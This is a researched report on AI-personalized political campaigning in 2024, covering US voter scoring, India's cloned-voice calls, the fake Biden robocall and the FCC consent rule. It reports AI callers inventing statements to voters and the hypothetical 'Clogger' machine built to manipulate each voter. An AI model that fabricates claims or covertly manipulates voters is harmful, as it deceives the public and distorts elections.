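# How political campaigns used AI to personalize their messages in the 2024 elections

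## What campaigns were expected to do with AI before 2024

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, sound or video on request. It became widely known after November 30, 2022, when the US company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that writes fluent prose in response to typed instructions. The 2024 elections were the first large round after that release. Simon and Altay (2025) estimate in *Don’t Panic (Yet)* that nearly half of the world's population had the chance to vote in 2023 and 2024.

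Many consultants, scholars and technology executives expected campaigns to use new AI tools to address voters individually. Personalization here means changing a message to fit the recipient, from inserting a name to holding a conversation. Campaigns already did some of this and had become fairly good at choosing whom to contact, but they were still slow at writing the messages.

### Choosing the audience

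Campaigns in the United States start from the voter file, the official list of registered voters that each state keeps. It gives each voter's address, date of birth and often a phone number, and shows which past elections they voted in but not whom they voted for. A 2002 federal law required every state to put its list into a single statewide digital database. Companies then joined the state lists into national files and added data from credit bureaus and consumer-data sellers. The raw lists are inexpensive, with prices ranging from nothing to $37,000 according to Ballotpedia's *Availability of state voter files*.

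Analysts turn the file into scores, which Nickerson and Rogers (2014) describe in *Political Campaigns and Big Data*. Nickerson had run experiments for Barack Obama's 2012 campaign. A behavior score is the probability that someone will vote, donate or volunteer. A support score runs from 0 to 100, and among 100 people who score 70, about 70 should prefer the candidate. A responsiveness score predicts how a person will react to being contacted. It is hard to produce because the campaign has to contact a random set of people, leave another random set alone, poll both, and then look for the kinds of people whom contact affected most.

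Microtargeting means using data about voters to choose who gets which message, with or without generative AI. *What You Need to Know About Generative AI's Emerging Role* (Di Fonzo, 2023) traces its rise to George W. Bush's 2004 campaign, which divided the electorate into segments as small as several thousand people. Obama's 2008 campaign used segments as small as a few hundred.

The data is less rich than popular accounts tend to suggest. Nickerson and Rogers found that most consumer variables add nothing to predictions of mass behavior once the analyst knows how people behaved before. The most important data campaigns buy is up-to-date phone numbers, because a volunteer reaches 10 to 15 people an hour by phone and two to four by knocking on doors. In *Commercial Voter Files and the Study of U.S. Politics*, Igielnik, Keeter and colleagues compared five commercial files with what members of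 a Pew Research Center survey panel had reported about themselves. On average, the files had the right party for 67% of people. Education was missing or wrong 48% of the time, and household income 63%. Simon and Altay point out that outside the United States, what a party can know about voters depends on local law and its budget.

Some of what campaigns called AI in 2024 was this older scoring work with better statistics. Sasha Issenberg, a journalist who wrote a history of data-driven campaigning, told Politico that summer that "there's nothing conceptually new about this."

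### What became cheap

Campaigns could use scores to choose an audience, but people still had to write the messages. A campaign with forty segments needed forty messages, and it could not write a separate letter to each of a million voters. In theory, generative AI removed that limit.

*A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023) compared the cost of using people and AI to write covert propaganda, an activity related to campaigning. Based on the wages that Russian outfits reportedly paid, a short social media post cost about $0.44 when a person wrote it, compared with about a quarter of a cent using OpenAI's most powerful model at the time. At those prices, a million short messages would cost $440,000 if written by people and $2,400 with the model.

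Nobody has read those million messages, however. Musser expected most operations to keep a human checker, and the condition for saving money then fits on one line. Let α be how many times faster a person can produce and check a machine's draft than write one from scratch, and let p be the share of drafts good enough to use. The machine wins, roughly, when

α > 1/p

If staff can check a draft four times as fast as they can write one, a campaign breaks even when one in four of the model's drafts is usable. Musser estimated that a highly reliable model could save up to 70% of the cost of content, which leaves at least 30% still to pay. The cost is near zero only for messages that no one on the campaign reviews.

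A candidate has more to lose than a propagandist when AI writes her messages, because she may have to answer for whatever they promise. For *Generative AI in Political Advertising*, LaChapelle and Tucker (2023) asked ChatGPT to write an ad for a fictional candidate. The ad promised local jobs and lower drug prices, which their instructions hadn't mentioned. Reading a million such messages to catch promises like these would take about 2,800 hours at ten seconds each.

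Campaigns were expected to personalize audio as well as text. A voice clone is a synthetic voice, built from recordings of a real person, that can say things the person never said. A candidate has time to record only a limited number of greetings, but with a voice clone, the campaign can give the software a list of names and have it generate a greeting for each one.

Not every AI supplier wanted this business. OpenAI's 2023 rules barred political campaigning "by generating high volumes of campaign materials" (Tech Brew, 2023), which appeared to rule out what forecasters expected campaigns to do.

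### Three grades of personalization

Carol Jensen, an invented voter, is 52, lives outside Milwaukee and has voted in three of the last four general elections. A campaign can personalize a message to her by inserting her name, by tailoring it to her group or main concern, or by talking with her.

The simplest way to personalize a message is to insert the voter's name and leave the rest the same for everyone. The campaign needs a name and a working phone number or address. Mail-merge software was inserting names in letters long before ChatGPT. AI added a clone of the candidate's voice that can greet each voter by name, which parties in India went on to use on a very large scale. Campaigns can deliver the message by letter, email, text or one-way call, an automated call that plays a message and cannot answer the voter. AI does not correct outdated phone numbers, reduce the phone company's charge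 for the call, or stop voters from hanging up.

To tailor a message to a voter's group or main concern, a campaign has to guess something about her. It might guess that Carol worries about her local hospital closing. The best evidence is what she has done herself, such as telling a canvasser or opening every campaign email about health care. Without that, the campaign has to infer her concern from her age, her neighborhood and a statistical model. AI saves the most writing on this kind of message, since a dozen versions can become hundreds. LaChapelle and Tucker thought AI could rework messages for subgroups "hundreds if not thousands of times daily". But the ad space, postage or text message that carries the hospital appeal costs the same as before, and Carol's attention is no easier to win. The guess may also be wrong. The income listed in a commercial file is often inaccurate, so appeals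 tailored to it would often not fit the people who received them.

In a conversation, Carol asks about the hospital and a language model composes a reply, which no staff member can approve before she gets it. This can happen in a two-way AI phone call, in a chat window or by text. Campaigns had tailored digital messages for years, so Foos (2024), in *The use of AI by election campaigns*, identifies the ability to respond to a voter's own arguments as the new and possibly transformative part. The campaign needs less data about Carol because she supplies her concerns as she talks. But it needs an accurate account of the candidate's positions for the model to draw on, and a lawful way to contact her. Foos expects the scale of such conversations in each country to depend on whether campaigns can lawfully contact voters there.

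The expensive part of using a chatbot to persuade voters is getting them to talk to it. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) bought ads on Meta's platforms inviting people to chat with a bot. They spent $199.74 and got 55 conversations. Running the model cost about $0.05 per conversation, but with the ads included, each conversation cost $3.68, so almost 99% of the money went on ads. In a second round, they offered $1 for taking part. Of the 8,253 people who saw that ad, only 73 (under 1%) had a conversation in which they made at least two statements. A campaign might do worse, since these ads came from a university and people tend to respond to universities more readily.

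### The forecasts

Predictions about AI's role in the 2024 election began to pile up in the spring of 2023. "This will be the AI election," said Tom Newhouse of Convergence Media, a Republican digital firm that used AI itself, in the Committee on House Administration Democrats' *How AI is already changing the 2024 election* (2023). Newhouse expected it to be far more disruptive than the Facebook elections of 2008 and 2012. On May 16, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate hearing that one of his greatest concerns was AI models' ability to persuade and to provide "one-on-one interactive disinformation", The Spokesman-Review reported.

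The political scientist Archon Fung and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig gave the fullest version a few weeks later, in an essay that Scientific American also ran as *How AI Could Take Over Elections*. They imagined a machine named Clogger, built only to win votes for its client. Clogger would write unique messages for each of millions of voters and hold ongoing conversations with them. It would improve through reinforcement learning, in which software tries things, gets a score for each attempt and does more of what scores well. Fung and Lessig thought that once one presidential campaign had such a machine, the other would have to get one too.

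Clogger's reinforcement learning would need feedback on whether its messages won votes, but ballots are secret and records of who turned out arrive only after the election. Clogger would have to learn from clicks, replies and polls instead. Larry Huynh, president of the American Association of Political Consultants, warned in Politico that engagement with an ad is not always persuasion. A machine trained on clicks might just become very good at pleasing people who already support the candidate.

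People who were building or studying campaign tools mostly expected less, at least for 2024. Di Fonzo interviewed several of them in the autumn of 2023. Mike Nellis, who ran the Democratic fundraising company Quiller AI, described an "intern-like" assistant that wrote first drafts of emails. His forecast was about the most modest, even though he had a product to sell, perhaps because such an assistant already existed. The researcher Nathan Sanders could picture voters questioning an AI avatar of a candidate, especially in local races, but thought the technology was not ready. Ben Winters of EPIC, a privacy and civil liberties group, doubted that such bots would describe a candidate's views accurately. Francis Suarez, the mayor of Miami, had already launched a chatbot for his presidential run, but it played pre-recorded videos and failed to answer many questions directly.

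LaChapelle and Tucker took a middle position. They thought AI was most promising for small campaigns that could not afford a digital team, and for getting supporters to donate or vote rather than for changing minds. They also worried that AI-written text would be bland. In January 2024 Darrell West of the Brookings Institution predicted, in Katie Couric Media's *How A.I. Could Sway the 2024 Election*, that AI would help campaigns target the 5, 6 or 7% of voters who were undecided by finding the best way to reach them and the issues that might move them. His prediction was mostly about scoring voters, and it could have come true without campaigns using chatbots to write messages.

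### Deepfakes and a campaign's own outreach

Much of the public worry was about deepfakes rather than personalized messages. A deepfake is AI-made audio or video that shows a real person saying or doing something that did not happen. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire reported a robocall in a voice that sounded like President Joe Biden's. The Nation (2024) observed soon afterwards that early attention to AI in campaigns had centered on such fakes, just as language-model tools for ordinary campaign work were arriving. One set of recommendations from the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy likewise suggested monitoring chatbots for microtargeting but keeping the "primary focus" on deepfakes and the information environment.

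Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns*, separate three uses that this attention ran together: internal campaign operations, voter outreach, and deception. They argue that the focus on deepfakes risks hiding commoner and more consequential uses. The software can be identical in each case. A clone of a candidate's voice is a deepfake when an opponent uses it to put words in her mouth, and an authorized clone when she has agreed to it and her own campaign uses it to greet Carol by name. (Carol may still come away believing that the candidate rang her personally, so consent does not settle every question about honesty.)

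Deepfakes are also easier to find than personalized calls. A deepfake that succeeds online spreads in public, where journalists and researchers can find and count it. A personalized call reaches one phone, and researchers can find it only if the recipient records it or the campaign shares its records. A researcher who searches social media for viral fakes could therefore miss millions of personalized calls.

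### Four questions about evidence

Chen and colleagues borrow the political scientist John Zaller's point that a voter has to receive a message before she can accept it. Laboratory studies usually don't test whether people would receive a message, because the participants have agreed to read whatever appears on the screen. Adding one question before receiving and one after accepting gives four questions to ask about any AI tool in an election, and answering them requires different evidence.

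- Did a campaign use it? Contracts, invoices, staff interviews or a recording of the call can settle this. A vendor's press release is weaker.
- Did it reach voters? This takes counts of calls answered and minutes listened, or of messages opened. The number of calls dialed is only a ceiling.
- Did it persuade them? Researchers need to give the message to some voters at random, withhold it from others, and compare the two groups afterwards. Asking people how persuasive they found a message is a poor substitute, since Chen and colleagues note that such ratings rarely track real changes in attitude.
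- Did it change a result? The votes it moved have to outnumber the margin, and they have to be in the right places.

Suppose a campaign calls a million people like Carol, 300,000 of them listen, and the call gets one in 200 listeners to vote for the candidate instead of staying home. The calls have produced 1,500 votes, which is enough to decide a race with a margin of 1,000 but not one with a margin of 50,000, even though the calls worked equally well in both.

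## Cloned voices in India's campaigns, 2020 to June 2024

India has 22 official languages, and almost a billion people were eligible to vote in its 2024 general election. No politician can speak every voter's language or visit more than a small fraction of voters. Indian campaigns tried using AI to overcome the language barrier in 2020, and by 2023 they were using it to make phone calls that addressed voters by name.

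### From a dubbed video to millions of calls

Just before Delhi's assembly election of February 8, 2020, two 44-second videos of Manoj Tiwari spread on WhatsApp. Tiwari led the Delhi branch of the Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), Prime Minister Narendra Modi's party. The videos showed him attacking the city's government, in English in one and in Haryanvi, a Hindi dialect, in the other, but he had recorded neither speech. VICE's *We've Just Seen the First Use of Deepfakes in an Indian Election* (2020) reports that a firm called The Ideaz Factory hired a dubbing artist to imitate Tiwari and used AI to match his lip movements to the audio. The firm's strategist, Sagar Vishnoi, admitted that its technology could not yet generate Tiwari's voice. The videos therefore did not use a cloned voice, although Outlook later described them as AI imitating his voice.

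A BJP official, Neelkant Bakshi, told VICE that the videos went to 5,800 WhatsApp groups and reached about 15 million people. That is roughly 2,600 people per group, ten times WhatsApp's group size limit in 2020, so most of the audience would have had to come from forwarding. Bakshi's account changed after the story came out. ThePrint's *Why the Manoj Tiwari deepfakes should have India deeply worried* reports that he first called the videos a pilot and then called the party a "victim of this technology". The BJP's rival won the election, according to an MIT summary of the case.

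By the state elections of 2023, software could produce the voice too. A company called iToConnect made 20 million calls in Telugu for 15 politicians, including a chief minister, the head of a state government. Its executive Abhishek Pasupulety described the calls in WIRED's *Indian Voters Are Being Bombarded With Millions of Deepfakes. Political Candidates Approve* (2024). Each lasted 30 seconds, and some asked for a vote while others wished the voter a happy birthday or religious holiday. Voters who did not realize they had heard an AI turned up at party offices, delighted that the candidate had phoned and known their names. Confused party workers then rang iToConnect to find out what was happening.

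The visits show that some people listened to the calls and believed them, but not that anyone changed their vote. Telangana, the Telugu-speaking state that voted that year, got a new chief minister from the rival Congress party, whom Shukla (2024), in *The Era of AI-Generated Election Campaigning is Underway in India*, mentions as recently elected. (The old one might have lost by more without the calls.)

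The 2024 general election ran in seven phases from April 19 to June 1. One of India's largest business messaging operators told WIRED that campaigns had made more than 50 million voice-clone calls in the two months before voting started. iToConnect reported making 25 million such calls in two weeks in Telangana and neighboring Andhra Pradesh. The two counts may cover different weeks, so they shouldn't be added together or used to calculate iToConnect's share of the total. If each of the 50 million calls went to a different person and all were answered, they reached about 5% of the electorate.

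Other campaigns were smaller. In Tamil Nadu, IndiaSpeaks Research Lab made 250,000 calls in the voice of a former chief minister. In another state, voters got hundreds of thousands of calls endorsing a local candidate in Modi's voice, cloned from speeches available online. The totals are uncertain, but the BBC's *AI and deepfakes blur reality in India elections* also describes automated calls in candidates' voices.

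### Making a copy of Shakti Singh Rathore

Shakti Singh Rathore, a 33-year-old BJP volunteer in Rajasthan, was not a candidate in 2024, but his job was to tell as many people as possible about Modi's programs. To do this, he went to Divyendra Singh Jadoun, whose nine-person company makes authorized clones. WIRED and The New York Times' *How A.I. Tools Could Change India's Elections* (2024) both described the work.

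Rathore sat in front of a green screen and talked. He had to look straight at the camera and move only his lips, because too much movement would break the algorithm. His words hardly mattered, since Jadoun needed only about five minutes of his voice and face.

Software then isolated Rathore's face in each frame and measured features such as the size of his lips and the direction of his gaze. AI models used these measurements to learn to predict how his face moves, while a separate program learned the rhythm and intonation of his voice. Jadoun told The New York Times that perfecting the face and matching the lips to the words often takes six to eight hours of adjustment. Voice calls don't require this work on the face, which may be why Jadoun charged less for an audio clone (60,000 rupees, or about $720) than for a video avatar (125,000 rupees, or about $1,500).

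The rest is mostly automatic. The campaign supplies a list of voters, and the software generates a separate message for each, with the voter's name and perhaps a benefit she has received. In one demonstration, it made about 20 greeting videos in four minutes. The videos go out over WhatsApp and the voice messages by phone. Rathore received information about who hadn't answered.

Reports differ on the size of Rathore's audience. WIRED gives the target as 300,000 potential voters around the city of Ajmer, while Rathore told The New York Times that he had reached about 1.2 million people with videos and calls. The smaller number may be the plan for one round and the larger a running total. Jadoun said he could make at most 10,000 videos a day, so 1.2 million would take four months. Unless he rented a lot of extra computing power, most of those people must have got a phone call.

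### The BJP's app and the welfare lists

Rathore had his voters' details on his phone, in a BJP app called SARAL. The consultancy Jarvis began building it in 2019 to manage the party's own workers, and more than 4 million of them now use it each month, according to WIRED. Members of the public can register too. Rest of World's *The Data Collection App at the Heart of the BJP's Indian Election* (2024) reports that the form asks for their caste, religion, profession and voter number.

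SARAL also ranks party workers by how many families they visit and how much data they collect. Rathore, who was 12th in his region in April and wanted to be first in Rajasthan, used AI calls to meet the app's targets. He paid for them himself and called the money an investment in his future with the party. Because he had this other reason to make the calls, his willingness to pay for them is weak evidence that they won votes.

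The most useful part of the app for personalization is its list of welfare recipients. In The Star's *Free food Modi makes sure every Indian knows whom to thank for* (2024), Rathore opened the list for a reporter and found a man who had received a cooking-gas cylinder, with his address and phone number. Unlike the income estimates in American commercial files, a welfare record shows what someone received, so a message thanking Modi for a cylinder is likely to reach a person who got one.

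It's unclear how these records got into a party's app. Rathore told WIRED they came "from the party". The Star reported that other local workers assumed the government had supplied them, because they were so accurate, while the BJP's head of technology said the party had collected its data by hand over ten elections. The BJP was already courting welfare recipients before the 2019 election, when Amit Shah told volunteers to contact more than 220 million families who had benefited from government programs, according to The Wire's *Your Personal Data, Their Political Campaign*.

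If the government did supply the lists, the details people gave to get gas or grain also went to a campaign, and no opposition party could get the same data. Parliament had passed a data protection law in August 2023, but it was not yet in force. On May 2, 2024, the Election Commission of India told parties to stop using surveys to sign voters up for benefits they were promising to provide after the election (*ECI directs all political parties to cease enrolling/ registering voters*, 2024). The order did not address lists of people who already received benefits.

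The government used welfare records for mass messaging that spring. Its Viksit Bharat Sampark program, officially a way to collect feedback on six welfare schemes, drew on the schemes' databases and the telecom regulator's list of subscribers. By March 17, 2024, it had contacted 64.5 million people through "AI bot calls" and about 420 million through WhatsApp chatbots, according to an official reply published by the Internet Freedom Foundation (2026), a digital rights group. The reply does not mention cloned voices. These were government calls, so they don't belong in the campaign total, but they outnumber the 50 million, and the figure comes from an official record instead of a seller. Human Rights Watch's *India Technology Use Shouldn't Undermine Free Fair Elections* (2024) notes that on March 21 the Election Commission told the government to stop sending voters messages that promoted its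 policies.

### Calls that could answer back

Most of the cloned calls were one-way, but Jadoun also built a two-way version. Software turned the voter's speech into text, a language model called Mistral wrote a reply, and the voice clone read it aloud. If the software mishears the voter, the model answers the wrong question. Each step also adds a delay, and people notice even short silences on the phone. Jadoun told Outlook that he had cut the delay to about 300 milliseconds.

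When Jadoun demonstrated the system to WIRED's reporters, the delays were obvious. The clone mispronounced words as an English speaker might and made things up. Once it got stuck repeating the same phrase whatever it was asked, and another time it introduced itself in English as "Rathore's AI avatar". Jadoun said the AI also invented things in some calls to real voters, and in one it spoke so loudly that it seemed to be screaming. Even companies with million-dollar projects considered two-way calls too unreliable for prominent politicians, and Outlook reported that Jadoun had used his system only as a test, in one small block of Rajasthan.

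The New York Times gave a more optimistic account, in which chatbots were already phoning voters and asking them about local programs such as free electricity. Narendra Singh Bhati, a resort owner, said goodbye to Rathore's clone at the end of its call. Both accounts may be right, because a call that asks a scripted question and records the answer can feel like a conversation but is much easier to build than one that can handle whatever the voter brings up.

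Diggaj Mogra of Jarvis, who oversees the BJP's 20,000 call-center operators, is one of the few potential buyers to have spoken on the record. He wanted AI to take over routine calls to party workers, such as those checking whether their posters had arrived. He told WIRED that sellers overstated what they could deliver, promising him a Ferrari when "you will get a red Fiat".

### What the calls cost

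Pasupulety said a call from a human call-center worker cost about 4 rupees, eight times as much as an AI call, or about half a rupee for the AI call. At those prices, iToConnect's 25 million calls would cost 100 million rupees (about $1.2 million) with human callers and 12.5 million ($150,000) with AI. Another seller, Sumit Savara, told Outlook that AI calls cost about 2 rupees each in batches of 10,000. At that price, the 25 million calls would cost 50 million rupees, and using AI would save half the cost of human callers instead of seven-eighths.

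A campaign also has to pay for the clone. If the clone costs F, a human call h and an AI call c, AI becomes cheaper once the number of calls N satisfies

N > F / (h − c)

If F is Jadoun's 60,000 rupees and the calls are charged at Pasupulety's prices, N is about 17,000. At Savara's price, N is 30,000, assuming he charges separately for the clone. A village council candidate might do better with a few people making the calls, but a parliamentary constituency has well over a million voters.

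The comparison with call centers makes AI calls look better than they should, however, because a person can answer questions, unlike a 30-second recording. AI calls are closer to ordinary recorded robocalls, which WIRED reports are cheaper. A campaign that chooses AI calls over robocalls therefore pays extra to have the voter's name spoken. One provider said that people stay on the line longer for AI calls, which would justify the extra cost if true.

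Rathore spent around $24,000. If he reached 1.2 million people, he paid 2 cents (about 1.7 rupees) per person, which is close to Savara's price. If he reached only 300,000, he paid 8 cents per person.

Shukla cites an estimate that parties would spend over $50 million on AI-generated campaign material in 2024, out of $16 billion for the whole election. Even at 2 rupees each, 50 million calls cost only about $1.2 million. Either nearly all of the AI money was spent on other things, such as videos and songs, or the estimate is too high.

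### Whether the calls worked

Nearly all the call volumes and success stories come from companies that sell the calls. Other writers have since repeated these claims without saying where they came from. An article for GNET (2024), a research network on extremism and technology, presents both the 50 million calls and the eightfold saving as fact. The sources also overlap, since Jadoun appears in most of the press coverage and in the main academic study.

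For *Generative Propaganda* (2025), Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues interviewed 37 people in India in June 2024, just after voting ended, including political consultants, influencers, fact-checkers and journalists. They sorted AI portrayals of politicians by whether they were flattering or hostile, and by whether the use of AI was obvious or hidden. They called authorized clones, which were flattering and hid the use of AI, "auth fakes". These included holiday greetings in a candidate's voice and speeches dubbed into other languages. Hostile deepfakes that hid the use of AI were rarer than the fact-checkers had expected.

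Daepp and colleagues also found creators using AI to turn stock footage into videos tailored to the audience's caste and occupation. Forecasters had expected this kind of tailoring by group to be AI's main contribution. The finding is better evidence than a sales pitch, but the interviews can't show how common the practice was or whether it persuaded anyone. The researchers acknowledge that they mostly spoke to experts and elites, not to the people who received the messages.

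Counts of news stories are also a weak guide to how much campaigns used AI. Dhanuraj, Harilal and Solomon, in *India*, reviewed 1,536 news articles from the first half of 2024 and found 62 separate AI cases. Such a count can give one parody video the same weight as 25 million phone calls. Fact-checks miss even more, because fact-checkers look for false claims and a birthday greeting from a candidate contains none. Only 12 of the 258 fact-checks that the Indian site BOOM did from March to May concerned AI images and videos, according to New Lines Magazine's *AI and Deepfakes Played a Big Role in India's Elections*.

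No one seems to have published a controlled test of whether cloned calls changed votes in India. A party could have run one fairly easily by choosing at random which polling stations' voters got the calls. Each station serves roughly 700 or 800 people, and Rest of World found that the BJP already uses past results to grade stations from "safe" to "difficult". Waghre (2026), in *Synthetic Media in Elections and Politics in India*, still describes the persuasive effect of AI outreach as unclear.

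### Did the voters know?

In their June essay *AI and the Indian Election*, also published as *Indian Election Was Awash in Deepfakes*, Schneier and Shukla (2024) argue that campaigns mostly used AI constructively, to connect with voters. They think authorized uses will probably make democracy more accessible, especially to poor and rural people who speak languages their leaders don't.

Sam Gregory, who directs the nonprofit Witness, objects that the politician's consent does not justify deceiving the voter. "Delightingly deceiving voters doesn't excuse the deception," he told WIRED. A defender could compare the calls to the letters with printed signatures that campaigns have long sent, which leave few people feeling cheated. Gregory says people are used to personalized letters, but a familiar voice on the phone goes further.

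Gregory's view fits the facts better. The voters who came to party offices in 2023 believed that the candidate had called them. In 2024, the team of Congress politician Vijay Vasanth made AI video calls meant to look as if he were speaking live. It is harder to say how much harm this did, since the politician would usually have been happy to give the message in person.

Jadoun said he disclosed his use of AI by labeling his videos and having his chatbots announce that they were AI. But Bhati, the resort owner, missed the announcement even though it was in the script, and Outlook doubted that such notices would mean much to rural voters who had never heard of voice cloning. Shukla, writing a few weeks before the favorable essay, also thought that disclaimers were not working as intended.

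Translation is easier to defend. When Modi gave a speech in Hindi that the audience heard in Tamil through earphones, he told them that AI was translating it. *The apocalypse that wasn't* (Schneier and Sanders, 2024), an end-of-year review, praises this use but does not mention India's cloned calls.

Authorization is harder to establish when the cloned politician is dead and cannot consent. IndiaSpeaks sent out calls in the voice of J. Jayalalithaa, a former chief minister of Tamil Nadu who died in 2016. Her party had agreed to the calls, but her family had not.

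### Rules since the election

The United States restricted AI voices in unsolicited calls early in 2024, but India had no comparable rule when its campaigns were making such calls. In February 2024, 15 organizations and more than 200 individuals asked Indian parties to promise publicly not to make deceptive synthetic media. None did, Waghre reports. Jadoun and two other AI companies published an ethics pledge. In *Deepfakes Underwhelm As Political Parties Rely On Cheap AI Voice Clones* (Rebelo, 2024), Jadoun says he later stopped taking political work partway through the election because of what parties were asking him for.

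The Election Commission has since issued three advisories, which Waghre describes. In May 2024, during voting, it told parties to take down unlawful synthetic posts within three hours of being notified. This does little about phone calls, which are over before anyone can complain. In January 2025 it asked parties to label synthetic campaign material. In October 2025 it required labels to cover at least 10% of the visible display, banned the use of anyone's voice or likeness without consent, and told parties to keep records of all synthetic material they make. For phone calls, the record-keeping rule could matter most, because there is usually no public copy to check. That same week, the technology ministry proposed labeling rules for online platforms.

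Enforcement has been weak. In November 2024, on the eve of voting in the state of Maharashtra, the BJP's official account posted what it said were leaked recordings implicating a rival politician in a scam. Fact-checkers judged that at least three of the clips were probably AI-generated. Waghre found no public evidence that the commission had acted, and in January 2026 the posts were still up.

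## Limited use in the United States, and candidate chatbots in Britain and Japan

In December 2023, Shamaine Daniels, a city council member in Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, began phoning likely Democratic primary voters with a voice program named Ashley. Its makers said her campaign was the first in the world to use two-way AI calls. Few other American campaigns followed. In February 2024, a federal regulator confirmed that calls using AI voices require the voter's consent, and campaigns that used generative AI that year mostly used it for office work.

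### A caller named Ashley

Daniels was running for the US House of Representatives in Pennsylvania's 10th district, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A Pa. congressional candidate became the first in the world* (2023). *Promise and Peril* (Jackson and Harper, 2025) incorrectly says she ran for the state legislature, and *Self-Regulation Won't Prevent Problematic Political Uses of Generative AI* (Woolley and Trauthig, 2024) incorrectly places Ashley in New Hampshire.

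Ashley told voters that it was an AI tool and was recording the call. It then composed answers to their questions about Daniels, and offered a call from a person if it had no answer. An Associated Press story carried by iNFOnews describes a demonstration in which it explained her positions on health care and education accurately, pausing a few seconds before each reply. When asked about snacks, it called Cheetos "health-conscious". Its makers gave it a machine-like voice because people in their tests preferred that to more realistic ones.

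Ashley held conversations with voters, the most ambitious kind of personalization, but on a tiny scale. It had made between 1,000 and a few thousand calls by mid-December, while one Indian company would soon make 25 million one-way calls in two weeks. Many voters gave one-word answers, as they might to a bank's phone menu. Daniels told Jackson and Martin (*Forget Deepfakes*, 2024) that the longest conversation lasted about three minutes. Neither she nor Ashley's makers would disclose the price, except to say that it was between that of a recorded robocall and that of a paid human caller, as it was in India.

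Daniels valued Ashley partly for polling. A two-question poll had cost $15,000 in 2023, while Ashley could ask open-ended questions for much less, and software could summarize the transcripts. But people willing to talk to a robot about politics are not a random sample, so the calls were more like a large focus group than a poll. Daniels did not win the seat, and nobody seems to have tested whether the calls gained her any votes.

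### The fake Biden call and the consent rule

On January 21, 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters got a call in a clone of Joe Biden's voice, urging them to skip the primary and save their vote. The caller also disguised the number the call came from, according to a May release from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone calls (FCC, 2024). Steve Kramer, a political consultant, organized the call. One of his clients was Dean Phillips, who was running against Biden, but Kramer admitted acting without Phillips's knowledge, according to the law firm Perkins Coie. The call was a deepfake, but it wasn't personalized, because everyone heard the same recording.

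Lingo Telecom, which transmitted the calls, agreed to pay a $1 million penalty, WBUR (2024) reported. The FCC fined Kramer $6 million for the disguised caller ID, not for the cloned voice, according to its *Forfeiture Order* (2024). A New Hampshire jury acquitted him of all state charges in 2025, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025). In a civil suit brought by the League of Women Voters, a federal court entered a default judgment against him after he failed to appear.

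On February 8, the FCC issued a ruling that affected other campaigns, *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024). The fake Biden call drew attention to the ruling, but the FCC had opened its inquiry in November 2023 and had already indicated that cloned voices probably fell under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991, which restricts calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice". The FCC reasoned that a voice clone is artificial because no person is speaking. It applied the same reasoning to wholly synthetic voices and to software that responds to the person called, so the ruling covers both an Indian-style birthday greeting and a caller like Ashley.

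The consent in question is the voter's. An authorized clone has the politician's permission, which does nothing to satisfy the American rule. What a campaign needs depends on the kind of phone, as the FCC explains in its guide for campaigns:

- To call a mobile phone with an artificial voice, the campaign needs the owner's prior express consent, which the owner can withdraw at any time.
- It can call a home landline without consent, but no more than three times in any 30 days.
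- On either, the message has to begin by identifying who is responsible for it.

Headlines saying that the FCC had made AI voices in robocalls illegal were therefore exaggerated, as the law firm Wiley pointed out in *FCC Extends Regulatory Reach Over AI* (2024).

The rule still blocked the Indian method of calling everyone on a list in a cloned voice. An American campaign can buy the same sort of list, but buying a voter's mobile number does not give it that voter's consent to automated calls. Suppose a campaign has numbers for a million voters, of which 800,000 are mobiles, and 40,000 of the mobile owners have agreed to automated calls. It can use the candidate's cloned voice to call those 40,000 and the 200,000 landlines, but not the other 760,000 voters. The 40,000 probably signed up because they already liked the candidate, so calling them might raise money or turnout but would reach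 few undecided voters.

The ruling may explain only part of this. Recorded robocalls to mobile phones already needed consent, so a cautious lawyer would have advised against mass calls using cloned voices in 2023 too. The ruling did end the hope that an AI voice able to hold a conversation might count as a live caller, because the FCC explicitly refused an exception for technology sold as the equivalent of a live agent.

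Campaigns could still have volunteers read AI-written scripts aloud or send AI-written texts by hand, which the FCC allows without prior consent. They could also put chatbots on their websites or send AI-written emails tailored to each recipient. The phone rules explain why Americans did not get millions of calls in cloned voices, but not why campaigns made so little use of these other methods.

### Jason Palmer and the presidential chatbots

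Jason Palmer, a little-known investor, ran for the Democratic presidential nomination. His campaign used AI to write texts and emails that answered voters' questions about his background and policies, and his website had an avatar that replied in his voice and likeness, according to an article reposted by the venture firm New Markets VP. On March 5, 2024, he beat Joe Biden by 51 votes to 40 in the caucus of American Samoa, a US territory he had never visited, according to WHYY's *Who is Jason Palmer?*

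Palmer gave AI part of the credit for his win in Business Insider's *Long shot Democratic challenger for president credits AI* (2024), and Schneier and Sanders repeat the claim in their review of the year. The claim could be true because the AI messages would not have needed to persuade many people. If six of Palmer's voters had chosen Biden instead, Biden would have won 46 to 45. But Palmer also held town halls on Zoom and talked to voters himself, and no comparison separates the effect of those efforts from that of the AI messages. A result that six people could reverse is also weak evidence of how the same tools would work in a state with millions of voters.

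Other presidential candidates put chatbots of themselves online, with less success. Jackson and Harper list Phillips, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. and Francis Suarez, whose bot used pre-recorded videos and appeared in 2023. OpenAI suspended Phillips's and Kennedy's bots, though Kennedy's returned after his campaign switched suppliers. Schneier and Sanders judge that AI companies' bans on political use did not matter much in 2024. The ban was a real obstacle for these two bots, but a campaign could get around it by changing suppliers.

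### What campaigns used AI for

Most campaigns were less adventurous. For *Political Machines*, a University of Texas at Austin study, Martin, Jackson and colleagues (2024) interviewed people in the business between January and April 2024. Hendrix (2024), in *How Are Political Campaigners in the US Using Generative AI?*, lists 21 interviewees: eight Democratic and four Republican consultants, three vendors, one candidate and five others. The candidate was Daniels, and one of the vendors had built Ashley, so some of the study's most enthusiastic testimony about talking to voters is based on the same few thousand calls.

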